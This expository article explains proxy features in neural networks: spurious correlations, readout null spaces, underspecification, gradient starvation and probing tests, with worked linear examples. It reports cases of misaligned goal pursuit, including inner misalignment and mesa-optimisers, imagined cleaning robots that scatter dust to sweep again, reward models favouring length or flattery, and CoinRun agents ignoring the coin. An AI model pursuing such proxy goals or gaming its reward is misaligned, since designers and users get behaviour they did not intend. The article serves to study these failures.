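# Proxy features in learned representations and how the design of objectives can block them

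## Objectives, representations and proxy features

To train a machine-learning model, a designer chooses a network with many adjustable weights, a body of data, and an objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, such as a classifier's loss (a measure of its error on labelled examples) or an agent's expected reward. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the model does well on the objective. The model can do well for a reason the designer didn't intend, by relying on a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the data but predicts it just as well. Such a property is called a proxy feature. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays instead of signs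 of the disease. A proxy can go unnoticed through training and testing, and then determine what the model does once the data change.

### A model as representation and readout

A network can be divided into two parts. The first and much larger part turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), the representation. The second part, the readout, turns that list into an output. The readout is often a single matrix W, so that the output is W h(x). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a body that computes a representation of the text so far and a matrix that converts it into one score for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. In an image classifier, the last layer converts the representation into one score per class.

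Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes the loss L on some examples, calculates how L would change under a small change to each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights and η for the step size. The gradient reaches the readout directly and passes through it to the layers that compute h(x). If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the derivative with respect to h(x) is Wᵀg. The designer's intention affects these updates only through the choice of L and the data. If two settings of the weights give the same loss on every training example, the objective does not favor either, and which one training reaches depends on factors such as the starting weights and the architecture.

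For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write the objective as a formula, so developers fit one to human judgements. In the loop that *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes, a policy (the model that acts or answers) produces behaviour, people compare pairs of samples, supervised learning fits a network called the reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted reward. For language models, developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model and replace its output matrix with a single weight vector u. The reward for answer y to prompt x is then r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the model's representation of the prompt and answer. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines open reward models, one of which reduces a representation of 4,096 numbers to one score in this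 way. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that someone can recover from the representation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of how much a text discusses cats. A direction is a fixed vector along which h(x) moves as a feature grows stronger. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, which comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Researchers found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man"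 minus "woman", so adding the gender vector "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives a vector close to "queen".

Peng and colleagues write the representation of an input x as h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M, where zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present and aᵢ is its direction. The number of features M can far exceed the number of coordinates in h(x), as long as each input involves only a few features. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two named players, England and a decisive win, but almost none of the other things a text might be about.

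The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store features as directions. Its strong form, which covers all features, looks false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Many features do correspond to single directions, however. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it steered the model's text towards the bridge. Sometimes the hypothesis appears to fail because researchers are looking for the wrong feature. In a network that had learned the board game Othello from game records, linear probes (simple readouts fitted to test for a feature) distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network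 lacks the information.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues, against much current practice, that writing a feature into a representation and reading it out take different vectors. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has direction (1, 1). Adding a multiple of (1, 0) strengthens only the first feature. But a probe that takes the dot product with (1, 0) picks up both features, because both directions have a 1 in the first coordinate. The vector that reads the first feature alone is (1, −1). The vectors for writing and reading are easy to confuse because software represents both as lists of numbers of the same length.

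### Intended features and proxy features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard example of a proxy, as a thought experiment. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The animal's shape is the intended feature, which is the property the designer wants the model's behaviour to depend on. The landscape is a proxy feature, which predicts the label (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward) on the training data but is not what the designer wants the model to depend on. Much of the literature calls intended features "core" and proxies "spurious".

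A training loss can leave open which of two features a readout uses. Let h(x) = (s, b), with s = +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and b = +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Let the readout compute w₁s + w₂b and call a positive result "cow". Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. Then s = b throughout, the output is (w₁ + w₂)s, and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The readouts (1, 0), which uses shape, and (0, 1), which uses landscape, therefore have the same loss. But for a cow on a beach, s = +1 and b = −1, so the first gives +1 and the second gives −1. Gradient descent does not favour either feature, because it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and so preserves the initial difference between them. An outside investigator faces the same problem, since, as Peng and colleagues point out, nobody can disentangle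 two features that always occur together in the data.

Real data contain exceptions, such as a few cows on sand, which break the tie in principle but may have little effect in practice. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a numerical problem in which the label depends only on the animal, but the animal's signal is multiplied by 0.01 and the background's by 1. A readout can still reach zero error using only the animal, but this requires large weights, so a training run that stops before reaching them may produce a solution that uses the background.

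The cow on the beach also has some basis in observation. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recogniser labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". Beyond this anecdote, the paper's main experiment used wildlife cameras fixed at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier's error was 19% on new pictures from the places it had trained on and 41% at places it had not. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The gap was proportionally as large as before, so background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place and may contribute.

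A network that classifies images by landscape may still encode the object's shape. A feature is encoded if someone can recover it from the representation, and used if changing it changes the output. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on composite images whose top half held a simple digit and whose bottom half held the picture that defined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the output followed the digit, and accuracy on the worst mismatched combination was 0%. Yet a new linear readout from the same representation identified the bottom picture with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It did less well on photographs of cars and trucks, where the intended feature was much harder to learn than the proxy.

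Pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds showed a milder version of the same effect. With 95% of the training birds on the matching background, the network scored 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, and 93.7% once the researchers replaced the scenery with plain grey. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, which may have supplied much of their ability to recognise birds. The result on the earlier composite images did not depend on such pretraining.

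Showing that a model uses a proxy is harder than showing that it encodes one, and requires an intervention on the model. A reward model's score is a dot product, so one can split it exactly into a contribution from each component of the network, but the largest contributions are not necessarily the most important. Nadaf tested this by swapping each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measuring how the reward changed. The ranking by this effect did not match the ranking by contribution, with an average correlation of −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. Other parts of the network may compensate for a change to any one component.

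### A wrong objective, and a right one that leaves the matter open

Sometimes the objective itself is at fault. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving network that learns to imitate human drivers. A model can improve its average imitation by getting slightly better at predicting routine driving on wide roads while getting worse at rare hazards, and it then scores better on the objective than a safer model. More training on the same objective does not help, so the designer has to change what the objective rewards.

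The cow classifier's loss does not have this fault. It penalises a misclassified cow on any background, and a network that relied on shape would satisfy it perfectly. On the available pictures, so would a network that relied on landscape. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would treat both cases as one, because they count the choice of data as part of the objective (they use "proxy" for the loss and data together, not for a feature). That is consistent, but it hides a practical difference, which is that penalising errors more heavily would not help the network recognise a cow on a beach. Different data might help, and so might a further requirement on what the model is allowed to depend on.

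The loss and training data together do not always determine which features a model relies on. Razin and colleagues compared the reward model described above with an "implicit" one, which derives the reward from the probability that the language model assigns to the answer. Both versions started from the same language model and were trained on the same preferences with the same loss. Across six language models of one to eight billion parameters, the implicit version was generally less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, which the researchers attribute to its heavier reliance on the particular tokens in an answer. On mathematics and code, it did as well or better.

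Preference training can turn a proxy feature in one model into a wrong objective for another. A reward model trained on sound comparisons may still learn to reward length or flattery, because the answers people preferred tended to be longer or more flattering. The policy is then trained to maximize that reward.

### Proxy alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is an influential early statement of the problem in AI safety. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It concerns the mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal goal. It distinguishes outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the designer's intention and the training objective, from inner alignment, which means closing the gap between the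 training objective and the model's internal goal. In a simple example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

In proxy alignment, the internal goal is a stand-in for the training objective and is causally related to it in the training environment. For example, a cleaning robot might maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps floors clean until the robot gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot might maximise the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, which works well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

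Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect such proxies. A proxy often takes less computation than the intended goal. For example, a child can avoid pain without working out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They also argue that most models that do well in training will have a wrong goal, because many goals fit the training data equally well and few of them are right. However, the number of wrong goals alone does not tell us how likely a model is to learn one, since gradient descent does not sample evenly from the goals that fit.

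Another example shows a limit on what better data can do. A button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns the lamp on, and reward depends on the lamp. The delay in the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But a model that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamplight, and training selects on behaviour, so the delay doesn't help training favour the second model.

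A model can be much simpler than a mesa-optimiser and still rely on a proxy feature. The cow classifier does no search and has no goal, yet it depends on the wrong property. The classifier and the imagined robots share an objective that a model can satisfy equally well by depending on different features. The questions are therefore which features an objective can leave unconstrained, when that matters, and what a designer can add to constrain them. The answers depend largely on how a change in the weights or the representation can leave the objective's value the same, because this can happen in more than one way and the remedies differ.

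## Directions an objective cannot see

Let L(θ) be the value of the objective on the training data when the model has weights θ. A direction v in the space of weights is unobserved if L(θ + tv) = L(θ) for every t in some interval around zero. A zero slope at θ isn't enough, because the slope is zero in every direction at the bottom of any smooth valley. Similarly, a direction n in the space of representations is unobserved if, for every t in some interval around zero, L stays the same when tn is added to h(x) for every training input x.

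Some changes to the weights preserve the loss but follow a curve through weight space instead of a straight line, and these are easier to describe as transformations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry of the loss as an invertible map T on the weights with L(T(θ)) = L(θ). It then classifies symmetries by whether they also preserve the output on every possible input, the output on a particular batch of data, or only an average over a distribution. A proxy can do harm because a map that preserves the output on one batch can still change it on other inputs.

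### A score built from two features

Suppose that a representation consists of two numbers, h = (a, b). The intended feature is a, the proxy is b, and b = 3a in all the training data. The readout computes the score w₁a + w₂b, and the target is a itself, so the designer wants w = (1, 0). On the training data the score equals (w₁ + 3w₂)a, and the squared-error loss is

L(w) = ½ E[a²] (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)²,

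where E[a²] is the average of a² over the training examples. The loss depends on the two weights only through w₁ + 3w₂. Adding t(3, −1) to the weights raises w₁ by 3t and lowers 3w₂ by 3t, so the sum stays the same and (3, −1) is an unobserved direction.

The gradient is E[a²](w₁ + 3w₂ − 1) · (1, 3). Every step of gradient descent is therefore a multiple of (1, 3), which is perpendicular to (3, −1). A run that starts from (0, 0) stays on the line c(1, 3) and reaches zero loss where c + 9c = 1, at w = (0.1, 0.3). With E[a²] = 1 and a step size of 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15) to (0.075, 0.225), and the error halves with each step.

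At the end of training, the intended feature contributes 0.1a to the score and the proxy contributes 0.3 × 3a = 0.9a, so 90% of the score comes from the proxy. Because b is three times as large as a, the gradient for w₂ is also three times as large, and the resulting weight is then multiplied by the larger input. The training loss does not reveal this, and neither does a test on fresh data from the same source, where the score is still exactly a. But on an input with a = 1 and b = −3, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 instead of 1.

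Training can also start from nonzero weights, which can always be written as c₀(1, 3) + k(3, −1). Training moves c₀ to 0.1 and leaves k unchanged, so the final weights are (0.1 + 3k, 0.3 − k), and the score on the new input is −0.8 + 6k. A run with k = 0.3 ends at (1, 0), the readout the designer wanted. A run with k = −1/30 ends at (0, 1/3), which gives the intended feature no weight and scores the new input −1. Both runs end with zero training loss. Longer training doesn't change k, and neither does fine-tuning on more data in which b = 3a.

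Exceptions in the data remove the exact tie. If b = −3a in one training example out of a hundred, whatever the size of a, then (1, 0) is the only readout with zero loss. But the loss is still about 280 times less curved in its flattest direction than in its steepest. At the step size above, gradient descent halves the error in the steep direction at every step and needs nearly 400 steps to halve it in the flat one. In practice, then, a direction can be unobserved to a greater or lesser degree, and a nearly flat direction has much the same effect as a flat one if training stops early.

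### Three kinds

The direction (3, −1) matters because moving along it changes what the model does on new data. Many other unobserved directions have no such effect. The table separates three kinds of unobserved direction and shows whether a proxy in each can affect behaviour.

| Kind | Present weights, training data | After a new readout or fine-tuning | After the data shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparameterisation: h becomes Dh and W becomes WD⁻¹ | No | The same readouts remain possible, but further training may reach a different one | No |
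| Readout null space: Wn = 0 | No | Yes | No, as long as W stays fixed |
| Underspecification: equal outputs on the training data only | It may supply most of the score, with correct outputs | Yes, unless the new data separate the features | Yes |

The table omits changes that alter the outputs but not the loss, such as adding a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt.

### Reparameterisation

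If D is an invertible matrix, replacing the representation h(x) with Dh(x) and the readout W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh(x) = Wh(x). This holds for every input x, including shifted data, so a reparameterisation alone can never change behaviour. It also doesn't expand what a later readout can compute, since any readout V of the old representation is equivalent to VD⁻¹ on the new one. In the running example, a network could store 10b in place of b and divide the second weight by ten. The proxy would be ten times larger in the representation but would still supply 90% of the score.

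*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applied this operation to small trained networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and the raw outputs moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the geometry of the representation changed. The cosine similarity between pairs of inputs, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, shifted by 0.13 on average. An input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap (shared neighbours divided by all the neighbours on either list) of 0.72, which corresponds to replacing one or two of the ten. The overlap was almost the same in a small network for classifying photographs. So the length of a proxy's direction, or its angle to the intended feature's direction, may reflect the choice of coordinates rather than how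 the model behaves.

The operation requires a compensating change in whatever uses the representation. Rescaling h without adjusting W is an ordinary intervention and generally changes the output. A nonlinear layer between h and W also restricts which D will work.

The other qualification is that if training resumes, the change of coordinates can affect which of the equally good readouts gradient descent reaches, even though it has no effect on any existing readout. With g again the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, gradient descent changes W by −η g h(x)ᵀ. In the new coordinates it changes WD⁻¹ by −η g h(x)ᵀDᵀ, which is a change of −η g h(x)ᵀDᵀD in the old coordinates. The two updates agree for every input only if DᵀD is the identity, meaning that D is a rotation or reflection. Suppose the network in the running example stores b/3 instead of b, and someone trains a new readout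 from zero. Both stored numbers now equal a on the training data, so both weights end at 0.5. The proxy's share falls from 90% to 50%, and the score at a = 1, b = −3 is 0.

Comparing two models' representations is also a poor way to find out whether they rely on the same proxy. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two-layer linear networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, and dissimilar functions with similar representations. They find that networks whose function is robust to noise in the weights have less of this freedom and must use task-specific representations.

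### The readout null space

A readout W with k rows, applied to a representation h of d numbers, has a null space of at least d − k dimensions. The reward model that Nadaf examined reduces 4,096 numbers to one score, so its null space has 4,095 dimensions. If n is a direction in the null space, then W(h + tn) = Wh for every t, so a proxy that varies only along n has no effect on the output. This remains true after the data distribution shifts, because the equation holds for every h.

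The null space depends on the readout's weights. With the intended weights (1, 0), the null direction in the running example is (0, 1), so the readout doesn't use b even though the representation encodes it in full. With the learned weights (0.1, 0.3), the null direction is (3, −1), which is also the unobserved direction in the weights. Adding (3, −1) to the representation leaves this readout's score the same on any data, but adding it to the weights leaves the score the same only where b = 3a.

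A change in the earlier layers can also add new information to the representation along n without changing any output, and a later readout can pick that information up. This is a reparameterisation in the broad sense, but it isn't a change of coordinates, because no invertible D could produce it.

The derivative of the loss with respect to h(x) is Wᵀg, and its component along n is (Wn)ᵀg, which is zero because Wn = 0. The earlier layers therefore receive no signal through this example's representation to strengthen or remove the proxy along n. The readout's update, however, is proportional to g h(x)ᵀ, which includes whatever h(x) contains along n, so the readout starts using the proxy as soon as the remaining errors correlate with it.

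Suppose the network has the ideal readout (1, 0), and a developer fine-tunes the readout to produce 2a instead of a, on data where b = 3a. The updates are again multiples of (1, 3), and training ends at (1.1, 0.3). The proxy, which the old model did not use and the new task did not require, now supplies 0.9 of every 2 units of score. At a = 1, b = −3, the score is 0.2 instead of 2.

Trained networks encode much that their task doesn't need. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on synthetic pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently and only one of them determined the label. Training made the other two harder to recover from the upper layers, but a linear readout still recovered them at rates above chance. Some of this information is present before training. In an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, a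 linear readout could already identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. The presence of a feature in a representation is therefore not evidence that the objective rewarded it. These experiments didn't test whether the classifiers' outputs responded to the leftover features, so they show that representations commonly contain features a new readout could use, but not that those features lie exactly in the old readout's null space.

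The effect was benign in Kirichenko and colleagues' composite images, where a new readout recovered an intended feature that the old output had ignored. It is less benign in reward models, because a developer builds one by putting a new readout on a language model full of features that the preference data don't cover. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, with the same preference data and settings. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third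 of the way through training.

This is good evidence that a reward model's behaviour depends on features its preference data didn't select. It is less clean as evidence about null spaces, because the original language models' word probabilities show the same split, so their old readouts already used these features, and because fine-tuning adjusted the body of the network as well as the new readout. In a second dataset, training on around 100,000 comparisons appeared to be enough to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, although models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that amount.

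### What a probe can and cannot establish

Researchers usually look for a proxy inside a network by training a probe for it. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the proxy, but the probe's weights need not resemble the ones the model uses. In the running example with readout (1, 0), a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers b perfectly even though the model's output never depends on b.

The strength of a feature in the representation doesn't show how much the network uses it either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network generalised perfectly on both, but the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. An investigator who ranked features by variance would have dismissed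 half of what the network was doing. Lampinen and colleagues follow neuroscientists who count a pattern of activity as a representation only if an observer can decode the information from it and intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a test of that second condition for BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They first fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property. They then projected the representation onto the probe's null space, which deletes the direction the probe had used, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. Finally, they passed the edited representation to BERT's output layer and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

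A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing that information changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the output layer evidently did not rely on it. Removing information about a word's part of speech, which a probe could identify with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

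Two details limit the phrase result. First, BERT's input in these runs included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's actual training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, by about one percentage point. Second, the test covers only what happens after the edited layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier and left a trace of them behind.

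Deleting directions does damage whatever they encode, so the test needs controls. Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. For part of speech, accuracy was 90% after random deletions, which makes the fall to 62% after targeted deletions convincing. For grammatical dependencies, such as subject and object, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it fell to 12% with random deletions, so the researchers' conclusion that BERT needs this information rests on a small difference. A second control restores the deleted property and retrains the output layer to see whether performance recovers. For dependencies it recovered only to 74%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall pattern of results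 and proposes two deletion methods that should remove the target property more precisely.

Deletion tests whether the model needs the information. A complementary method, activation patching, takes the part of the representation that a probe has identified and copies it from one input into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, explains that if the output moves towards the one expected for the first input, the copied part is sufficient to influence the behaviour. Copying b from one input to another would not change the score of the readout (1, 0), but it would shift the score of (0.1, 0.3) by 0.3 for every unit of difference in b.

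Neither intervention works if the investigator has only the original training data. In the running example, all the training representations lie on the line through (1, 3). A probe for b trained on them by gradient descent from zero will point along (1, 3), because it is subject to the same tie as the model. Deleting that direction reduces every training representation to zero, and therefore the score too, even for the readout (1, 0), which doesn't use b. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the proxy. With inputs on which a and b vary independently, the probe points along (0, 1), and deleting that direction leaves the score of (1, 0) unchanged while reducing the score of (0.1, 0.3) to 0.1a. An investigator therefore needs data that separate the two features to detect the problem, and the same data could have helped prevent it.

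### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made the general case that training leaves important behaviour undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because selecting on the score alone does not favour a model that behaves correctly there.

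They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the best possible score on the training distribution requires the proxy. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion that they judge to be cancerous, and one diagnostic network relied heavily on the ink. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the picture lacks, in which case a model that ignored it would score worse. But in the running example, the readouts (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.3) both have perfect scores. If the best score requires the proxy, repeated training runs should all show the same defect; otherwise, the defect may vary with details that nobody regards as important, such as the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices.

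D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the inverse of the average duration of infection. The early data determine this difference but not its two parts, just as the loss in the running example determines only w₁ + 3w₂. Models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value for the duration affected which model a run returned.

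Genetics has a real example of nearly interchangeable features. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so a predictor can use any one of a cluster. Researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that used different variants from the same clusters. All performed similarly on British test subjects but varied far more on other subjects, and how well a predictor did in one group was barely related to how well it did in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

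For large networks, nobody can write down the set of equally good solutions, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the test images, but only to 0.3 points on images with altered brightness. The amount of variation hidden by the standard test therefore depends a good deal on how the images are changed.

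However, average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7%, and variation between seeds can't explain a fall of 56 points that all 50 networks shared. Some of that fall may be due to lost detail in the images, but the networks would also fail together if every run resolved an open question in the same wrong way. In the running example, every run that starts from zero ends at (0.1, 0.3) and gives −0.8 on the new input, although the data permit the correct readout. Disagreement between runs shows that the data left something open, but runs can also agree on a question the data didn't settle. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative indicator.

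Their experiments with BERT come closest to measuring reliance on a particular proxy. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models were almost equally accurate. They then had each model compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and measured how closely its association of each profession with women followed the proportion of women employed in it. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. The training data was compatible with heavy or light reliance on the gender stereotype, and the random seeds determined how much each model relied on it.

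Later work found the same thing in reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model from five random seeds and fine-tuned each copy from five more seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracies on held-out data like the training data had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. The researchers then used each reward model to select the best of 16 candidate answers. On two of the tasks, summarising posts and giving helpful replies, the selections of two reward models with different pretraining seeds differed more than half the time at every model size.

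Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed with one another more than those from different runs did, but accuracy did not explain the difference. When one reward model was used to select an answer, others from the same run tended to score that answer highly, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. Fine-tuning with a new seed varies only part of what the preference data leave open, because the shared pretrained representation has already fixed the rest.

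## How training comes to rely on a proxy

The loss in the running example is no lower at the readout (0.1, 0.3) than at (1, 0), yet every run that starts from zero ends at (0.1, 0.3). This happens because gradient descent moves a weight quickly when its feature is large, frequent or easy to compute, and stops moving every weight once the error is gone. A proxy with any of those advantages can therefore come to determine the output before the network has learned the intended feature.

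### Large features take most of the score

Let the proxy be b = ka on the training data, where k was 3 before. By the same steps as before, a run from zero reaches zero loss on the line c(1, k) where c + k²c = 1, so the final weights are 1/(1 + k²) and k/(1 + k²). The intended feature contributes a/(1 + k²) to the score. The proxy contributes its weight times ka, and its share of the score is therefore

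k²/(1 + k²).

The proxy accounts for half the score when k = 1, 90% when k = 3, and 99% when k = 10. k is squared because a feature's size affects both the gradient and the output.

A feature's salience is the strength with which it enters the representation, and so the gradient. The formula has no bias towards proxies as such, and with k = 1/3 the intended feature gets 90%. But salience has no particular connection with what the designer wants. For example, the designer may want a model to recognize cows, but the meadow fills more of the picture than the cow does.

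Frequency has a similar effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a class in which one feature appears in every example and a second in only a fraction of them. The second feature's weight gets a gradient only from the examples that contain it, and that gradient shrinks as the first feature reduces the error on those same examples. The paper named this effect gradient starvation.

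### Simple features come first, and then the gradient runs out

Training can also come to rely on a proxy that is no larger or more frequent than the intended feature. Suppose that the intended feature a and the proxy b are equal on the training data, but the network needs two stages to compute a and only one to compute b. Let the score be uva + wb, where the weights u and v act in sequence on a, and the weight w acts on b. The target is a, E[a²] = 1, and r = 1 − uv − w is the remaining error. Each step of gradient descent changes w by ηr, u by ηrv and v by ηru.

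Starting from u = v = 0.1 and w = 0, the first step moves w ten times as far as u or v. With small steps, training ends at about w = 0.935 and uv = 0.065, so the proxy supplies about 94% of the score, although the two features are the same size. Without w, the same network would learn the intended feature completely, with uv rising to 1. Including w prevents this because all three updates contain the factor r, and w brings r close to zero before u and v have grown much.

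Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss −ln σ(m), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. Each example's gradient is then scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.007 when m = 5. If the proxy alone brings an example to m = 5, that example's gradient on the intended feature's weight is about 75 times smaller than at m = 0. The gradient never reaches zero, so longer training keeps changing the weights, but slowly.

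Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, opening a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the size of the outputs did. The penalty limits the network's response to the dominant feature, which leaves some error that the network can reduce by learning the other feature.

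They also proved a version of the claim for two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* the trained model's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0, which means that strengthening i lowers the final response to j. When the two features are coupled, because the same examples contain both, the stronger starves the weaker. The "features" in the theorem are directions in weight space, ranked by how strongly the outputs respond to them, and needn't correspond to anything a person would name. The theorem therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a particular network.

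Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is the same in training and in use, because ignoring the weaker features can then prevent overfitting.

### The agent that runs past the coin

Models that learn from reward show the same weakness. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of deep reinforcement learning agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the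 level and mostly ignored the coin.

The training levels were already diverse, but the variation in their layouts did not separate the coin from the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. The size of this effect may seem surprising, since one exception in a hundred produced only slow progress in the running example. A plausible explanation is that starvation also helps the designer. Once an agent has solved the ordinary levels, they supply little gradient, and most of what remains comes from the levels where running right fails.

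The coin had some influence on the agent's behaviour even without randomisation. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would miss it. Their agent missed it less often.

Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be easier to learn when they use simpler features than the reward or occur more often. Another of their games illustrates the second case. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

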